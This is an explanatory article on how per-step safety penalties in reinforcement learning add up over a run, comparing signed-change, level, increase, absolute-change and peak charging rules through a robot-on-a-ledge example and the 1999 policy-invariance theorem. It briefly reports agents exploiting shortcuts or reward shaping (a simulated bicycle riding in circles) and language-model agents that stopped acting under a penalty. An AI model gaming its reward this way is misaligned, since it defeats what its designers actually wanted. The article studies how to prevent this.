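# When per-step safety penalties cancel out and when they depend on the path

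## Background: adding up costs over a sequence of actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually shifts toward behavior that brings higher numbers. It will take any shortcut that raises its score, including a dangerous one. A common remedy is to assign a small cost to each step, add up the costs over the run, and either subtract the total from the program's score or set a limit on the total.

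The effect of a per-step penalty depends on how the penalties add up over a run. Some cancel, so the total depends only on where the run starts and ends. Others add up to a total that depends on the route, the time taken or the number of times the program doubles back. If the penalties cancel completely, the program cannot lower its total by going in circles, but for the same reason the penalties cannot restrain how it reaches its destination.

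### States, actions and return

For example, suppose a robot starts at Home and must reach Goal. The direct route passes the Ledge. A detour passes the Corridor and then the Landing. The robot may also wait or turn back at any point. Each place has a hazard level, a number that measures how dangerous it is to be there.

| Place | Hazard level |
|---|---|
| Home | 0 |
| Ledge | 5 |
| Corridor | 2 |
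| Landing | 2 |
| Goal | 1 |

The program that chooses the robot's moves is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes the robot's motors and the calculation that produces its score. An agent therefore cannot rewrite a penalty, even if it knows exactly how the penalty works.

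A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, which in this example is the robot's location. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in that state, such as moving to the Ledge or waiting, and a *transition* is the resulting step from one state to the next. Transitions can be random (a robot on a wet ledge can slip), but in this example every move succeeds. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. This requirement is called the Markov property, and a problem with this structure is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

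An agent's *policy* gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. For example, the robot's policy at Home could be to always head for the Ledge, or to toss a coin between the Ledge and the Corridor. An *episode* is one complete run, which here ends when the robot reaches Goal. Training changes the policy from episode to episode.

After each transition the agent receives a *reward*, a single number, and it learns to make the total as large as possible. In the chapter's examples, a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it escapes, which encourages it to hurry, and a robot that collects soda cans gets +1 for each can. A robot arm gets +1 for each object it puts in place and a small negative reward on every time step for jerky movement, which is effectively a step cost.

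The same chapter also advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want done, not how to do it. It warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Safety costs are hard to reconcile with this advice, because safety very often depends on how a task is done. A robot that teeters along the Ledge on its way to Goal completes its task, but its designer may object to how it got there.

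The total that the agent tries to maximize is the *return*. Designers usually give later rewards less weight in it, by means of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on. Suppose the only reward is 10 for arriving at Goal, and γ is 0.9. The direct route takes two steps and has a return of 9. The detour takes three and has a return of 8.1. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field, offers two reasons for discounting. One is the intuition that cash now is better than cash later. The other is mathematical: a sum of rewards that goes on forever may have no finite value, whereas with discounting it does, under reasonable conditions. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

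The alternative is a plain sum over a limited number of steps, with γ equal to 1. An exercise in the textbook chapter shows how this can go wrong. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot never gets any better at escaping. Every escape earns exactly 1, however many steps it takes. Because the return depends only on how the episode ends, it gives the robot no reason to prefer one path through the maze to another. Step costs can also add up to the same total for different paths.

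### Two uses of a step cost

A *step cost* is a number assigned to one transition, and it is positive for bad transitions. A simple choice is to set each step cost to the hazard level of the place the robot enters. The direct route, through the Ledge to Goal, then has a total cost of 5 + 1 = 6. The detour has a total cost of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

The designer can subtract this cost from the reward. With cₜ for the step cost at step t, a fixed weight w, and E for the average over everything that chance decides, the agent's problem becomes:

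maximize E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − w·cₜ) ]

The quantity w·cₜ is the *penalty*, and the robot's best choice depends on the weight w. Suppose the robot receives 10 for reaching Goal and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting, and the episode ends after 20 steps if it has not arrived. The direct route is then worth 8 − 6w and the detour 7 − 5w. Standing still at Home is worth −20, because the robot loses 1 on each of the 20 steps but incurs no hazard penalty. The robot therefore does best to pass the Ledge when w is below 1, take the detour when w is between 1 and 5.4, and stay at Home when w is above 5.4.

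Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe both failures. Too small a penalty teaches unsafe behavior, and too severe a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. They add that a designer cannot translate a desired level of safety into the right weight and check it before training. The robot's thresholds are easy to compute because it has only a few sensible options. In a realistic problem, the designer has to guess a weight, train, look at the result and guess again. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from outside reinforcement learning, a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs, while a method that works with the requirement directly can meet it in one. They object to weights only for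 non-negotiable requirements, and accept that a weight may be the better tool for a soft preference that is one consideration among several.

The other use of a step cost is to state the requirement as a limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is an MDP together with one or more cost functions, each of which assigns a number to every transition, and a limit for each. With a single cost and a *budget* d, the problem is:

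maximize E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

A policy is *feasible* if it keeps the expected total cost within the budget, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest return. Achiam and colleagues discount costs just as they discount rewards. Ray and colleagues, in their experiments, limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode. They assign a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction, so a budget of d = 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

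A common way to train under a budget d is to maximize the return minus λ times the excess of expected cost over d. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the *multiplier* λ as tending to rise while the policy violates the limit and to fall otherwise. At any moment, the agent is therefore learning from the reward r − λc, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) writes it. This is the penalty formula with λ in place of w, but the shared form does not establish that a budget is only a fixed weight that the algorithm finds for the designer.

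The robot provides a counterexample. With the same rewards as before and a budget of 5.5, the direct route costs 6, which is over the budget, while the detour costs 5 and has a return of 7. A robot that tosses a coin at Home and takes each route half the time has an expected cost of exactly 5.5 and an expected return of 7.5, which is the best any feasible policy can do. No weight on cost singles out this policy. The direct route is better at any weight below 1, and the detour is better at any weight above 1. At exactly 1, both routes are worth 2, and so is every mixture of them, so always taking the direct route scores as well as tossing the coin even though it breaks the budget.

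The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general argument that an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomize, so no single weighted reward can be relied on to pick it out. The post also concedes that it is hard to get people to accept randomness in engineering. The owner of the coin-tossing robot, for example, would have to explain that the robot is within its safety limit even though it passes the Ledge on half its trips.

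A budget therefore has a clearer meaning than a weight, and the two can lead to different behavior, but both are only as good as the step cost they use. Ray and colleagues respond to critics who argue that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behavior from the reward to the cost function. Part of their answer is that the methods for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide what kind of quantity the cost should be, and the robot's two routes show how much that choice matters.

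### Charging for the change in hazard

The designer could charge the robot for the *change* in hazard at each step instead of the hazard of each place it enters. Moving from Home to the Ledge raises the hazard level from 0 to 5 and costs 5. Moving on to Goal lowers it from 5 to 1, and the robot gets 4 back. A negative step cost is called a *refund*.

| Step cost | Direct route (Ledge) | Detour (Corridor, Landing) |
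|---|---|---|
| Signed change in hazard | 5 − 4 = 1 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 |
| Hazard of each place entered | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |

The two routes now cost the same, although one of them passes a place more than twice as dangerous as anything on the other. To see why, write each change as a difference. The direct route is (5 − 0) + (1 − 5). The Ledge's 5 appears once with a plus sign, when the robot arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. On the detour, (2 − 0) + (2 − 2) + (1 − 2), the Corridor and the Landing drop out in the same way. Only the first and last places survive. If Φ(s) is the hazard level of state s, then for any route from s₀ to s_T, of whatever length:

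[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call this cancellation *telescoping*. Every route from Home to Goal costs 1 − 0 = 1. With discounting, the step cost becomes γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total over T steps as γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which equals the undiscounted total, Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), when γ is 1.

Detours and waiting do not change this total. If the robot goes from Home to the Ledge and back, it loses 5 and then gains 5. If it waits, the hazard level does not change and it loses nothing. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the general rule that the rises and falls around a closed loop have equal sums. A single step on a loop can still bring a gain, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement on this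 point. For example, the robot gains 5 when it steps back from the Ledge, after losing 5 to get there.

By contrast, with the charge for each place entered, a trip to the Ledge and back adds 5 to the total, and every pause on the Ledge adds another 5.

Designers already use both sorts of term, sometimes together. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of simulated navigation tasks, rewards the robot at each step for how much closer it gets to its target and subtracts reward when it moves away. These rewards telescope as long as the target stays put, so the robot gains nothing by moving back and forth. The hazards on the floor carry a separate cost. In Safety Gym, the benchmark by Ray and colleagues from which these tasks come, that cost is by default 1 for every step on which the robot does something unsafe, and no later step cancels it.

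Achiam and colleagues allow a step cost to be any number, so a negative cost can offset an earlier positive one. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) and *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) define constrained problems with costs that are never below zero. The signed change in hazard can be negative, so it fits only the first definition.

A designer might want the signed change for a robot whose task reward already favors a good route. During learning, the charge of 5 at the Ledge and the refund afterwards give the robot immediate feedback when it moves into or out of danger, and it cannot gain by moving in and out repeatedly. The signed change also leaves the choice of route unaffected. With the rewards used earlier, the direct route is worth 8 − w and the detour 7 − w, so the direct route stays ahead by 1 whatever the weight. The signed change also suits a designer who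 cares mainly about the robot's final condition.

If the designer is worried about the Ledge itself, that steady lead of 1 is the problem, and the designer will want to add a penalty for every place the robot enters. This makes sense when harm builds up with exposure, as when each moment on a ledge adds another chance of falling. The drawback is that the robot is also penalized for taking time. One pause at the Landing raises the detour's total to 7, which is more than the direct route's total, even with the Ledge included.

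## Choosing what the penalty charges for

A *charging rule* turns hazard levels into per-step penalties. A designer could charge for the signed change in hazard or for the hazard of each place the robot enters. A designer could also charge for increases without refunding decreases, for every change in either direction, or only for the highest hazard the robot reaches. In the table below, s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, and M is the highest hazard level so far in the run, including the starting place. There is no discounting.

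| Charging rule | Step cost | Direct route | Detour | Ten round trips between Home and Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Increases only | max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Absolute change | ∣Φ(s′) − Φ(s)∣ | 9 | 3 | 40 |
| Level | Φ(s′) | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Peak | max(0, Φ(s′) − M) | 5 | 2 | 2 |

On the direct route the hazard rises by 5 and then falls by 4, so the signed change is 1, the increases total 5 and the absolute change is 9. A round trip to the Corridor raises the hazard by 2 and lowers it by 2, so over ten trips the signed change totals 0 and the absolute change totals 40. The level and increases-only totals for these trips are both 20, but only because the robot never lingers. If it paused for one step in the Corridor on every trip, the level total would be 40, while the increases-only total would still be 20.

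*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows how to write the highest hazard in a run as a sum of per-step penalties. The designer penalizes a step only by the amount its hazard exceeds M, the highest so far. The robot then gets a penalty of 5 when it first steps from Home onto the Ledge, and none for any later visit. The total is the peak hazard minus the hazard of the starting place, which is 0 here. M has to be part of the state because the robot's location alone doesn't determine its next penalty. Stepping from Home onto the Ledge adds 5 if the robot has never been there and 0 if it has.

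### An identity for increases

Three of the rules are closely related. For any route, let I be the sum of all the increases in hazard and D the sum of all the decreases, with D written as a positive number. The total absolute change is A = I + D, and the net change, which is the total under the signed rule, is N = I − D. Adding the two equations removes D:

I = (A + N) / 2

This matches the table, where (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for the direct route, (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for the detour, and (40 + 0)/2 = 20 for the round trips.

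The net change N is the same for every route with the same start and end, because the intermediate terms cancel. Two routes from Home to Goal therefore differ exactly twice as much in absolute change as in increases (9 − 3 = 6, against 5 − 2 = 3). If the robot always finishes at Goal, penalizing increases at some weight leads to the same choices as penalizing absolute change at half that weight, so the decision to count decreases only affects which weight to use.

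The two rules create different incentives when the agent can choose where to stop. We can rearrange the identity as A = 2I − N, so for the same increases, the absolute total is higher when the robot ends somewhere safer. A robot that steps onto the Ledge and stays there gets a penalty of 5 under either rule. If it goes back Home, its penalty for increases is still 5, but its absolute total rises to 10.

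The definition of N also gives I = N + D. Charging for increases only is the same as charging for the signed change and then keeping all the refunds. The withheld refunds account for the whole of the difference between routes. (The mirror image, paying for decreases without charging for increases, would let the robot profit from going back and forth.)

### What the robot does under each rule

Suppose the robot again gets 10 for reaching Goal and −1 for every step, and the run ends after 20 steps. Before any penalty, the direct route is worth 8, the detour 7, and standing still at Home −20. Subtracting w times each option's total penalty from these values and comparing the results gives the weights at which the robot's best choice changes.

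| Charging rule | Takes the detour when w is above | Stays at Home when w is above |
|---|---|---|
| Signed change | never | 28 |
| Increases only | 1/3 | 13.5 |
| Absolute change | 1/6 | 9 |
| Level | 1 | 5.4 |
| Peak | 1/3 | 13.5 |

As before, no weight on signed change makes the robot reach Goal by a route that avoids the Ledge. A very large weight keeps it at Home, but only because Goal is slightly more hazardous than Home.

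The level rule has the narrowest range of useful weights. The largest weight that still produces the detour is 5.4 times the smallest, compared with about 40 times for increases and peak and 54 times for absolute change. At least in this example, a designer who has to guess the weight is much more likely to miss with the level rule. Its range is narrow because each extra stop adds to the level total. If the detour had one more stop with a hazard of 2, its level total would be 7, and the robot would pass the Ledge at every weight low enough for it to leave Home. The detour's totals for increases and peak would still be 2.

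The level rule is also the only one of the five that depends on where the designer puts zero. Adding 1 to every hazard level leaves the differences between places unchanged, so the charges under the other four rules stay the same. The level totals become 6 + 2 = 8 for the direct route and 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 for the detour, so the detour loses its advantage. The added 1 is a charge for time. In the extreme case, every state has a hazard of 1 and the level total is the number of steps. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) write the problem of finishing as quickly as possible this way in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*.

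Standing still at Home incurs no penalty under any of the rules, so a robot with a penalty and no reward has no reason to leave. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They trained language-model agents on customer-service and system-administration tasks, with an automatic check that penalized forbidden actions such as repeating a request that someone had just refused. When they trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run. When they kept the reward for finishing, rewarded compliant actions, and provided some demonstrations of those actions, the agents mostly succeeded with almost no violations.

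Li and Shi then tried a harder benchmark, in which the agent types real commands into a computer. The penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agents had not become safer by doing less. Success was around 10% with or without the penalty, which is too low to show much about how the penalty would affect a capable agent's success. They advise penalizing specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps at all.

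Once the robot has left Home, its reason to go back depends on the rule. If its owner cancels the task while the robot is on the Ledge, only the penalty matters, and the robot can either stay there for ten steps or go Home and wait. If instead the robot is in the Corridor and a door ahead will stay shut for ten steps, it can wait there or go Home and be back by the tenth step.

| Charging rule | Ledge: stay | Ledge: go Home | Corridor: wait | Corridor: retreat and return |
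|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Increases only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Absolute change | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Level | 50 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Peak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the absolute-change rule, the robot will not turn back, because the rule also penalizes the way down. The level rule makes it leave the Ledge at once, and the signed-change rule rewards it for leaving. Under the increases rule or the peak rule, the robot is indifferent, so training could settle on either behavior.

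The shut door shows a weakness of penalizing increases in danger. A robot that still has to get to Goal does best to wait in the more dangerous place, because retreating adds no penalty but coming back does. Peak avoids this problem but has a worse one, since after the robot's first visit to the Ledge, the penalty does nothing to discourage further visits.

The same table applies to repair if the hazard level represents the amount of damage in a room and going Home represents fixing it. Under signed change, repairing the damage reverses the penalty for causing it. Under level, the agent keeps incurring a penalty until it makes the repair. Under absolute change, it incurs a penalty for the repair as well as the breakage, so it leaves the damage alone.

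### Finer time steps

Engineers change how many decisions a robot's controller makes per second for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose they double the number, so that the robot spends two short steps in each place instead of one long one. The direct route's level total rises from 5 + 1 = 6 to 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the detour's from 5 to 10, although the robot moves in exactly the same way for the same length of time. The direct route's signed changes become 5, 0, −4 and 0, which still add up to 1, and its peak is still 5. The totals for increases and absolute change also stay the same.

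Multiplying each level charge by the length of the step solves the problem. With steps half as long, the direct route's total penalty is 12 × ½ = 6 again. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) scales the whole reward of a simulated four-legged robot this way, so its weights are rates per second. The *Rewards* documentation page for mjlab, a robot-training library, describes the same scaling as the default for every term and states that a task running at 50 steps per second will have the same expected return at 200.

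That promise holds for levels, such as the force in a motor, but not for changes. A signed change does not need scaling, and if the designer scales it anyway, halving the step length halves the total. The discrepancy is larger for the library's penalty on the *squared* change in the robot's commands. If a command moves by 1 unit in a single step, the squared change is 1. At four times the step rate, the command moves by ¼ in each of four steps, and the squares add up to 4 × 1/16 = ¼. Scaling by step length divides this by four again, leaving a sixteenth of the original penalty for the same movement. One remedy is to divide the change by the step length before squaring it. Jeon, Heim and colleagues do this for a running robot in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. The result is a squared speed, which the designer can treat as a level and scale in the usual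 way.

With fine steps, penalties on increases and on absolute change have a different problem, which is that sensor noise adds to the total. Suppose the robot waits at the Landing and its sensor alternates between 2.0 and 2.1. Over 100 readings, the hazard appears to rise by 0.1 50 times, which adds 5 to the total for increases, as much as a visit to the Ledge. Twice as many readings would add 10. Noise barely affects signed change, because each false rise cancels a false fall, and it shifts the peak by at most 0.1. Anyone who penalizes increases in a measured quantity should therefore smooth the measurement first or ignore changes below some minimum size.

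### Matching the rule to the harm

The level rule fits harm that builds up with exposure, such as a dose of radiation or a constant chance per second of being hit. A penalty of zero then means no harm, so the designer knows where to set the zero point. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual forms of a safety cost: a flag for being in an unsafe state, or a function of the distance to the boundary of the safe region. Both are level charges, and the choice between them matters a great deal.

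Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, compared penalties on a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars it could not see. The pillars stood in roughly the same places in every episode, so the arm could learn to avoid them from its rewards alone. All versions included a fixed penalty for every step inside a pillar. With only that penalty, the arm learned to pass the pillars with 9.6 mm of clearance, because the penalty was zero everywhere outside them and taking longer reduced its reward. Hao then added a penalty for every step within 80 mm of a pillar, which grew with the square of the arm's depth inside that zone. The clearance rose to 47.9 mm. When Hao widened the pillars from the 30 mm radius used in training to 55 mm, the arm still reached its target without a collision in 89.4% of attempts, compared with 9.5% without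 the added penalty.

Raising the fixed charge to 25 or 50 times its original value helped much less. With the widest pillars, only one of ten training runs at 25 times and two of ten at 50 times produced an arm that succeeded safely at least half the time, while all 30 runs with the distance charge did. What the penalty charged for therefore mattered more than its weight, at least over the weights Hao tried. The distance charge also had drawbacks, as the level rule would lead one to expect. Paths became about 19% longer, and by the end of training the arm reached its target in 93.5% of test episodes at the original pillar size, compared with 99.0% without the distance charge.

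Hao stresses that the penalty applies to the field itself, not to changes in it. Penalizing the signed change would not have improved the clearance, because as long as the arm starts and finishes outside the 80 mm zone, the penalties on the way in are cancelled on the way out, however close it gets.

Some harms depend on a threshold instead of a sum. A bridge can carry any number of light trucks and collapse under one heavy one. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to summed costs for this reason: a run with many small costs and one severe violation can have a lower total than a run that is never in serious danger. Limiting the running total would not help, since small costs and large ones draw on the same allowance. They require instead that the highest cost in any state the policy can reach stays below a limit b:

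max c(s) ≤ b

Any limit from 2 up to just under 5 keeps the robot off the Ledge but lets it wait at the Landing indefinitely. A level budget of 5 also rules out the direct route, but the robot exceeds that budget if it pauses even once on the detour.

A peak penalty is weaker than a peak limit. At weights below 1/3 the robot still passes the Ledge, because the saved step outweighs the penalty, so a threshold that an agent must never cross calls for a limit. However, peak limits are harder to train under. With summed costs, the best multiplier on the cost is guaranteed, under mild conditions, to recover the best return possible within the budget. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail for their peak limit, even in a problem with two states. Their algorithm instead compares a scaled estimate of the return with the worst excess over the limit, and improves whichever is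 currently worse. Adding the highest value so far to the state, as Nägele and colleagues do, would turn the expected peak back into an ordinary sum and restore the guarantee, but a limit on the expected peak limits only the average peak across runs.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues limit the peak force with which their robot's feet strike the ground. In lunar gravity, a hard footfall can damage the leg or throw the robot off the surface, where it cannot steer. During training, one violation removes all later reward in the episode. The trained robot did not violate this limit or the other two they enforced the same way, though only in simulation.

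A peak penalty can still be useful when the worst moment can be more or less severe. Nägele and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander with a penalty on its top speed, because a fast descent heats the craft, and compared it with a lander penalized for its squared speed at every step. Across a range of weights, the peak penalty gave a better combination of task reward and top speed. Measuring top speed favored the peak penalty, but the comparison still shows a drawback of the summed penalty, which also discouraged moderate speeds that did no harm.

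Penalizing absolute change suits wear from movement, because a hinge wears both when it opens and when it closes. Ten round trips should be penalized ten times as much as one. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) adds two penalties of this kind to a set of simulated robot tasks. One penalizes the size of the change in the robot's command from step to step, and the other penalizes the size of the change in its joint velocities, to limit mechanical stress and vibration. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*, also penalize sudden changes of action when they train a controller for a humanoid robot.

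Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues had to reward smoothness instead of penalizing jerky movement, because their training method shrinks the whole reward, penalties included, for any step in which the robot breaks a limit. A penalty on jerky movement would therefore shrink exactly when the robot was doing something unsafe. Their smoothness reward is exp(−∣change∣/σ), which is 1 when the command does not change and approaches 0 for large changes. With this term, one large jump loses at most 1, while the same movement in ten small steps can lose more in total. A squared penalty has the opposite bias and favors many small steps. Only a penalty on the absolute change gives the same total however the controller divides up a steady movement.

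A penalty on absolute change discourages turning back, so it suits motor commands better than danger. Even for motor commands, it has the drawback of penalizing emergency stops, which change the command very abruptly.

Penalizing only increases suits damage that repair does not excuse. If a factory spills oil and cleans it up, the fish are still dead, and a second spill will kill more. If the cleanup canceled the penalty, the factory could spill as often as it liked. Some penalties for side effects truncate changes in this way. In robotics, the nearest equivalent is an energy penalty. mjlab's power penalty adds up the power that the motors put out and ignores any that flows back when a joint brakes, so a robot that raises and lowers a load ten times is penalized for all ten lifts. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use absolute power in their energy term, which counts braking too. By the identity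 for increases, a motor's absolute total is twice its positive total minus its net work, so for fixed net work the two measures rank movements in the same order.

Penalizing the signed change in hazard at each step suits cases where only the final condition matters. Someone who lends out a kitchen may not care how messy it gets during cooking, as long as it is clean afterwards. The designer could get the same total with a single penalty at the end, equal to the final hazard minus the initial hazard.

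Jeon and colleagues used signed change to give early feedback during training. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, with extra rewards for staying upright, keeping its body at a certain height and moving its legs symmetrically. In one version, the robot earned these rewards at every step based on its posture. In another, it earned them only when its posture improved and lost them when its posture got worse, with no discount inside the difference. The signed version learned hardly any faster, but it was much less sensitive to the reward weights, as one would expect of rewards that mostly cancel.

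Real tasks often involve more than one kind of harm, so a designer can combine rules. The robot's owner might care about its final condition and also want it never to enter the Ledge. Combining a penalty on signed change with a peak limit of 3 meets both goals. The robot then takes the detour at any penalty weight up to 27, and it can wait at the Landing as long as it needs without using up any allowance.

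## Testing whether a penalty cancels

A designer who assigns each state a hazard level and penalizes the signed change at each step already knows that the penalties will cancel. Often, though, an engineer writes the per-step penalty by hand or a program learns it from examples, and nobody has assigned a number to each state. The designer then has to find out whether a number Φ exists for each state such that every step's penalty equals γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). If such numbers exist, the penalty will have little or no influence on what the agent does once it is fully trained.

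### The 1999 theorem

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the central result. It studies reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Extra rewards can backfire, as when an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. The paper shows that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state, without changing which policies are best.

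A potential-based penalty also has this form, because subtracting w times the cost is the same as adding a term with −wΦ in place of Φ. The theorem therefore applies for every weight w.

The proof uses the quantity Q\*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and making the best possible choices afterwards. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q\*. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

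Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, goes through the proof for an added reward. For a penalty only the signs change. With the weight absorbed into Φ, add Φ(s) to both sides, then subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average and add it back:

Q\*(s, a) + Φ(s) = E[ r − (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) ]

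This is the Bellman equation of the penalized problem, with Q\* + Φ in place of Q\*. For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so Q\*(s, a) + Φ(s) is the value of action a in the penalized problem. Every action in s has gained the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

In the robot example, with the same rewards as before and no discounting, a penalty on the signed change at weight 1 lowers the value of the direct route from 8 to 7 and that of the detour from 7 to 6. Once the robot is on the Ledge, going on to Goal is worth 9 without the penalty and 13 with it, because of the refund of 4. Turning back to Home also gains 4, from 7 to 11. The penalty shifts the values of all the options in each place by the same amount, so the robot's preferences don't change.

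Klassen points out that the same shift applies to the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that the agent eventually reach a final state whatever it does, and that the potential there be zero. The robot that stayed at Home when the weight exceeded 28 did not meet these conditions, because its run could end in places with different hazard levels.

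The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier, similar theorem in operations research, from 1975, under the name "transformation method."

### Why no other term is sure to be harmless

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if an added term is not potential-based, it changes the best policy in some MDP. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) extended the theorem to games with several players, and their version of the converse needs only three states.

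Let f(s, s′) be the added term, with γ below 1. Pick a state Z and assume that staying there adds nothing, so f(Z, Z) = 0. (If it adds something, subtract that amount from every step. In an endless run this takes the same total from every policy.) Now compare going from X straight to Z with going through Y. The extra amount that f adds on the way through Y is

Δ = f(X, Y) + γf(Y, Z) − f(X, Z)

If Δ were zero for every X and Y, then f(X, Y) would equal f(X, Z) − γf(Y, Z), which is a potential-based term with Φ(s) = −f(s, Z). So if f is not potential-based, Δ is nonzero for some X and Y.

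The last step is to build a world where adding f changes the agent's best choice. At X, the agent chooses between going straight to Z and going through Y. Either way, it then stays at Z forever. The only task reward is Δ/2 for going straight. Without f, going straight is worth Δ/2 and going through Y is worth 0. With f, going through Y gains Δ relative to going straight, so it is worth Δ/2 more. If Δ is positive, the best choice switches from the straight path to the path through Y, and if Δ is negative, it switches the other way. Small changes to the construction cover the cases where two of the three states are the same.

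A safety designer usually wants to cause this switch, although people who shape rewards want to avoid it. Suppose Home had a second door that opened directly onto Goal, and the robot received 2 more reward for passing the Ledge. At weight 1, the signed-change rule gives a total penalty of 1 on either path, so the robot still passes the Ledge. The increases-only rule gives a total penalty of 5 by way of the Ledge and 1 through the door. The difference of 4 is larger than the extra reward, so the robot uses the door.

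The converse guarantees only that such a world exists. At weights below 1/3, the increases-only rule does not change the original robot's choice of route, although the rule is not potential-based. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe everything a designer can change without affecting the best policies when the dynamics are known. A new reward R₂ has the same best policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

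E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were best before. Here Ψ(s) is the new value of state s. The designer is therefore free to make inferior actions even worse, by any amount. The designer can also move a charge between the chance outcomes of one action. If a robot slips on half of its trips along a wet ledge, charging 10 for a slip and nothing otherwise has the same effect on its best policy as charging 5 every time.

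### Potentials as heights

The 1999 converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so as far as the designer knows, any state could lead to any other. A robot at Home, for example, might be on the far side of the building one step later. Designers usually know more than this. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave represent such partial knowledge as a map, with a point for each state and an arrow for each transition that might be possible. On a grid whose walls are unknown, the map has arrows only between neighboring squares.

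A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and a step cost assigns a number to each transition. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave call the operation that turns Φ into γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) the *gradient*, by analogy with the slope of a landscape. Physicists call gravity conservative because the energy needed to lift a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the two ends and not on the path between them. Similarly, a step cost is *conservative* if all endless paths from the same state have the same discounted total.

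*Calculus on MDPs* proves that the conservative costs are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials, meaning potentials that never exceed some fixed size. The total cost of a gradient telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Because Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀) on every path. Conversely, if a cost c is conservative, all endless paths from s have the same total, so we can define Φ(s) as minus that total. A path that begins with the step from s to s′ has total c(s, s′) − γΦ(s′), which equals −Φ(s) by definition, so c(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

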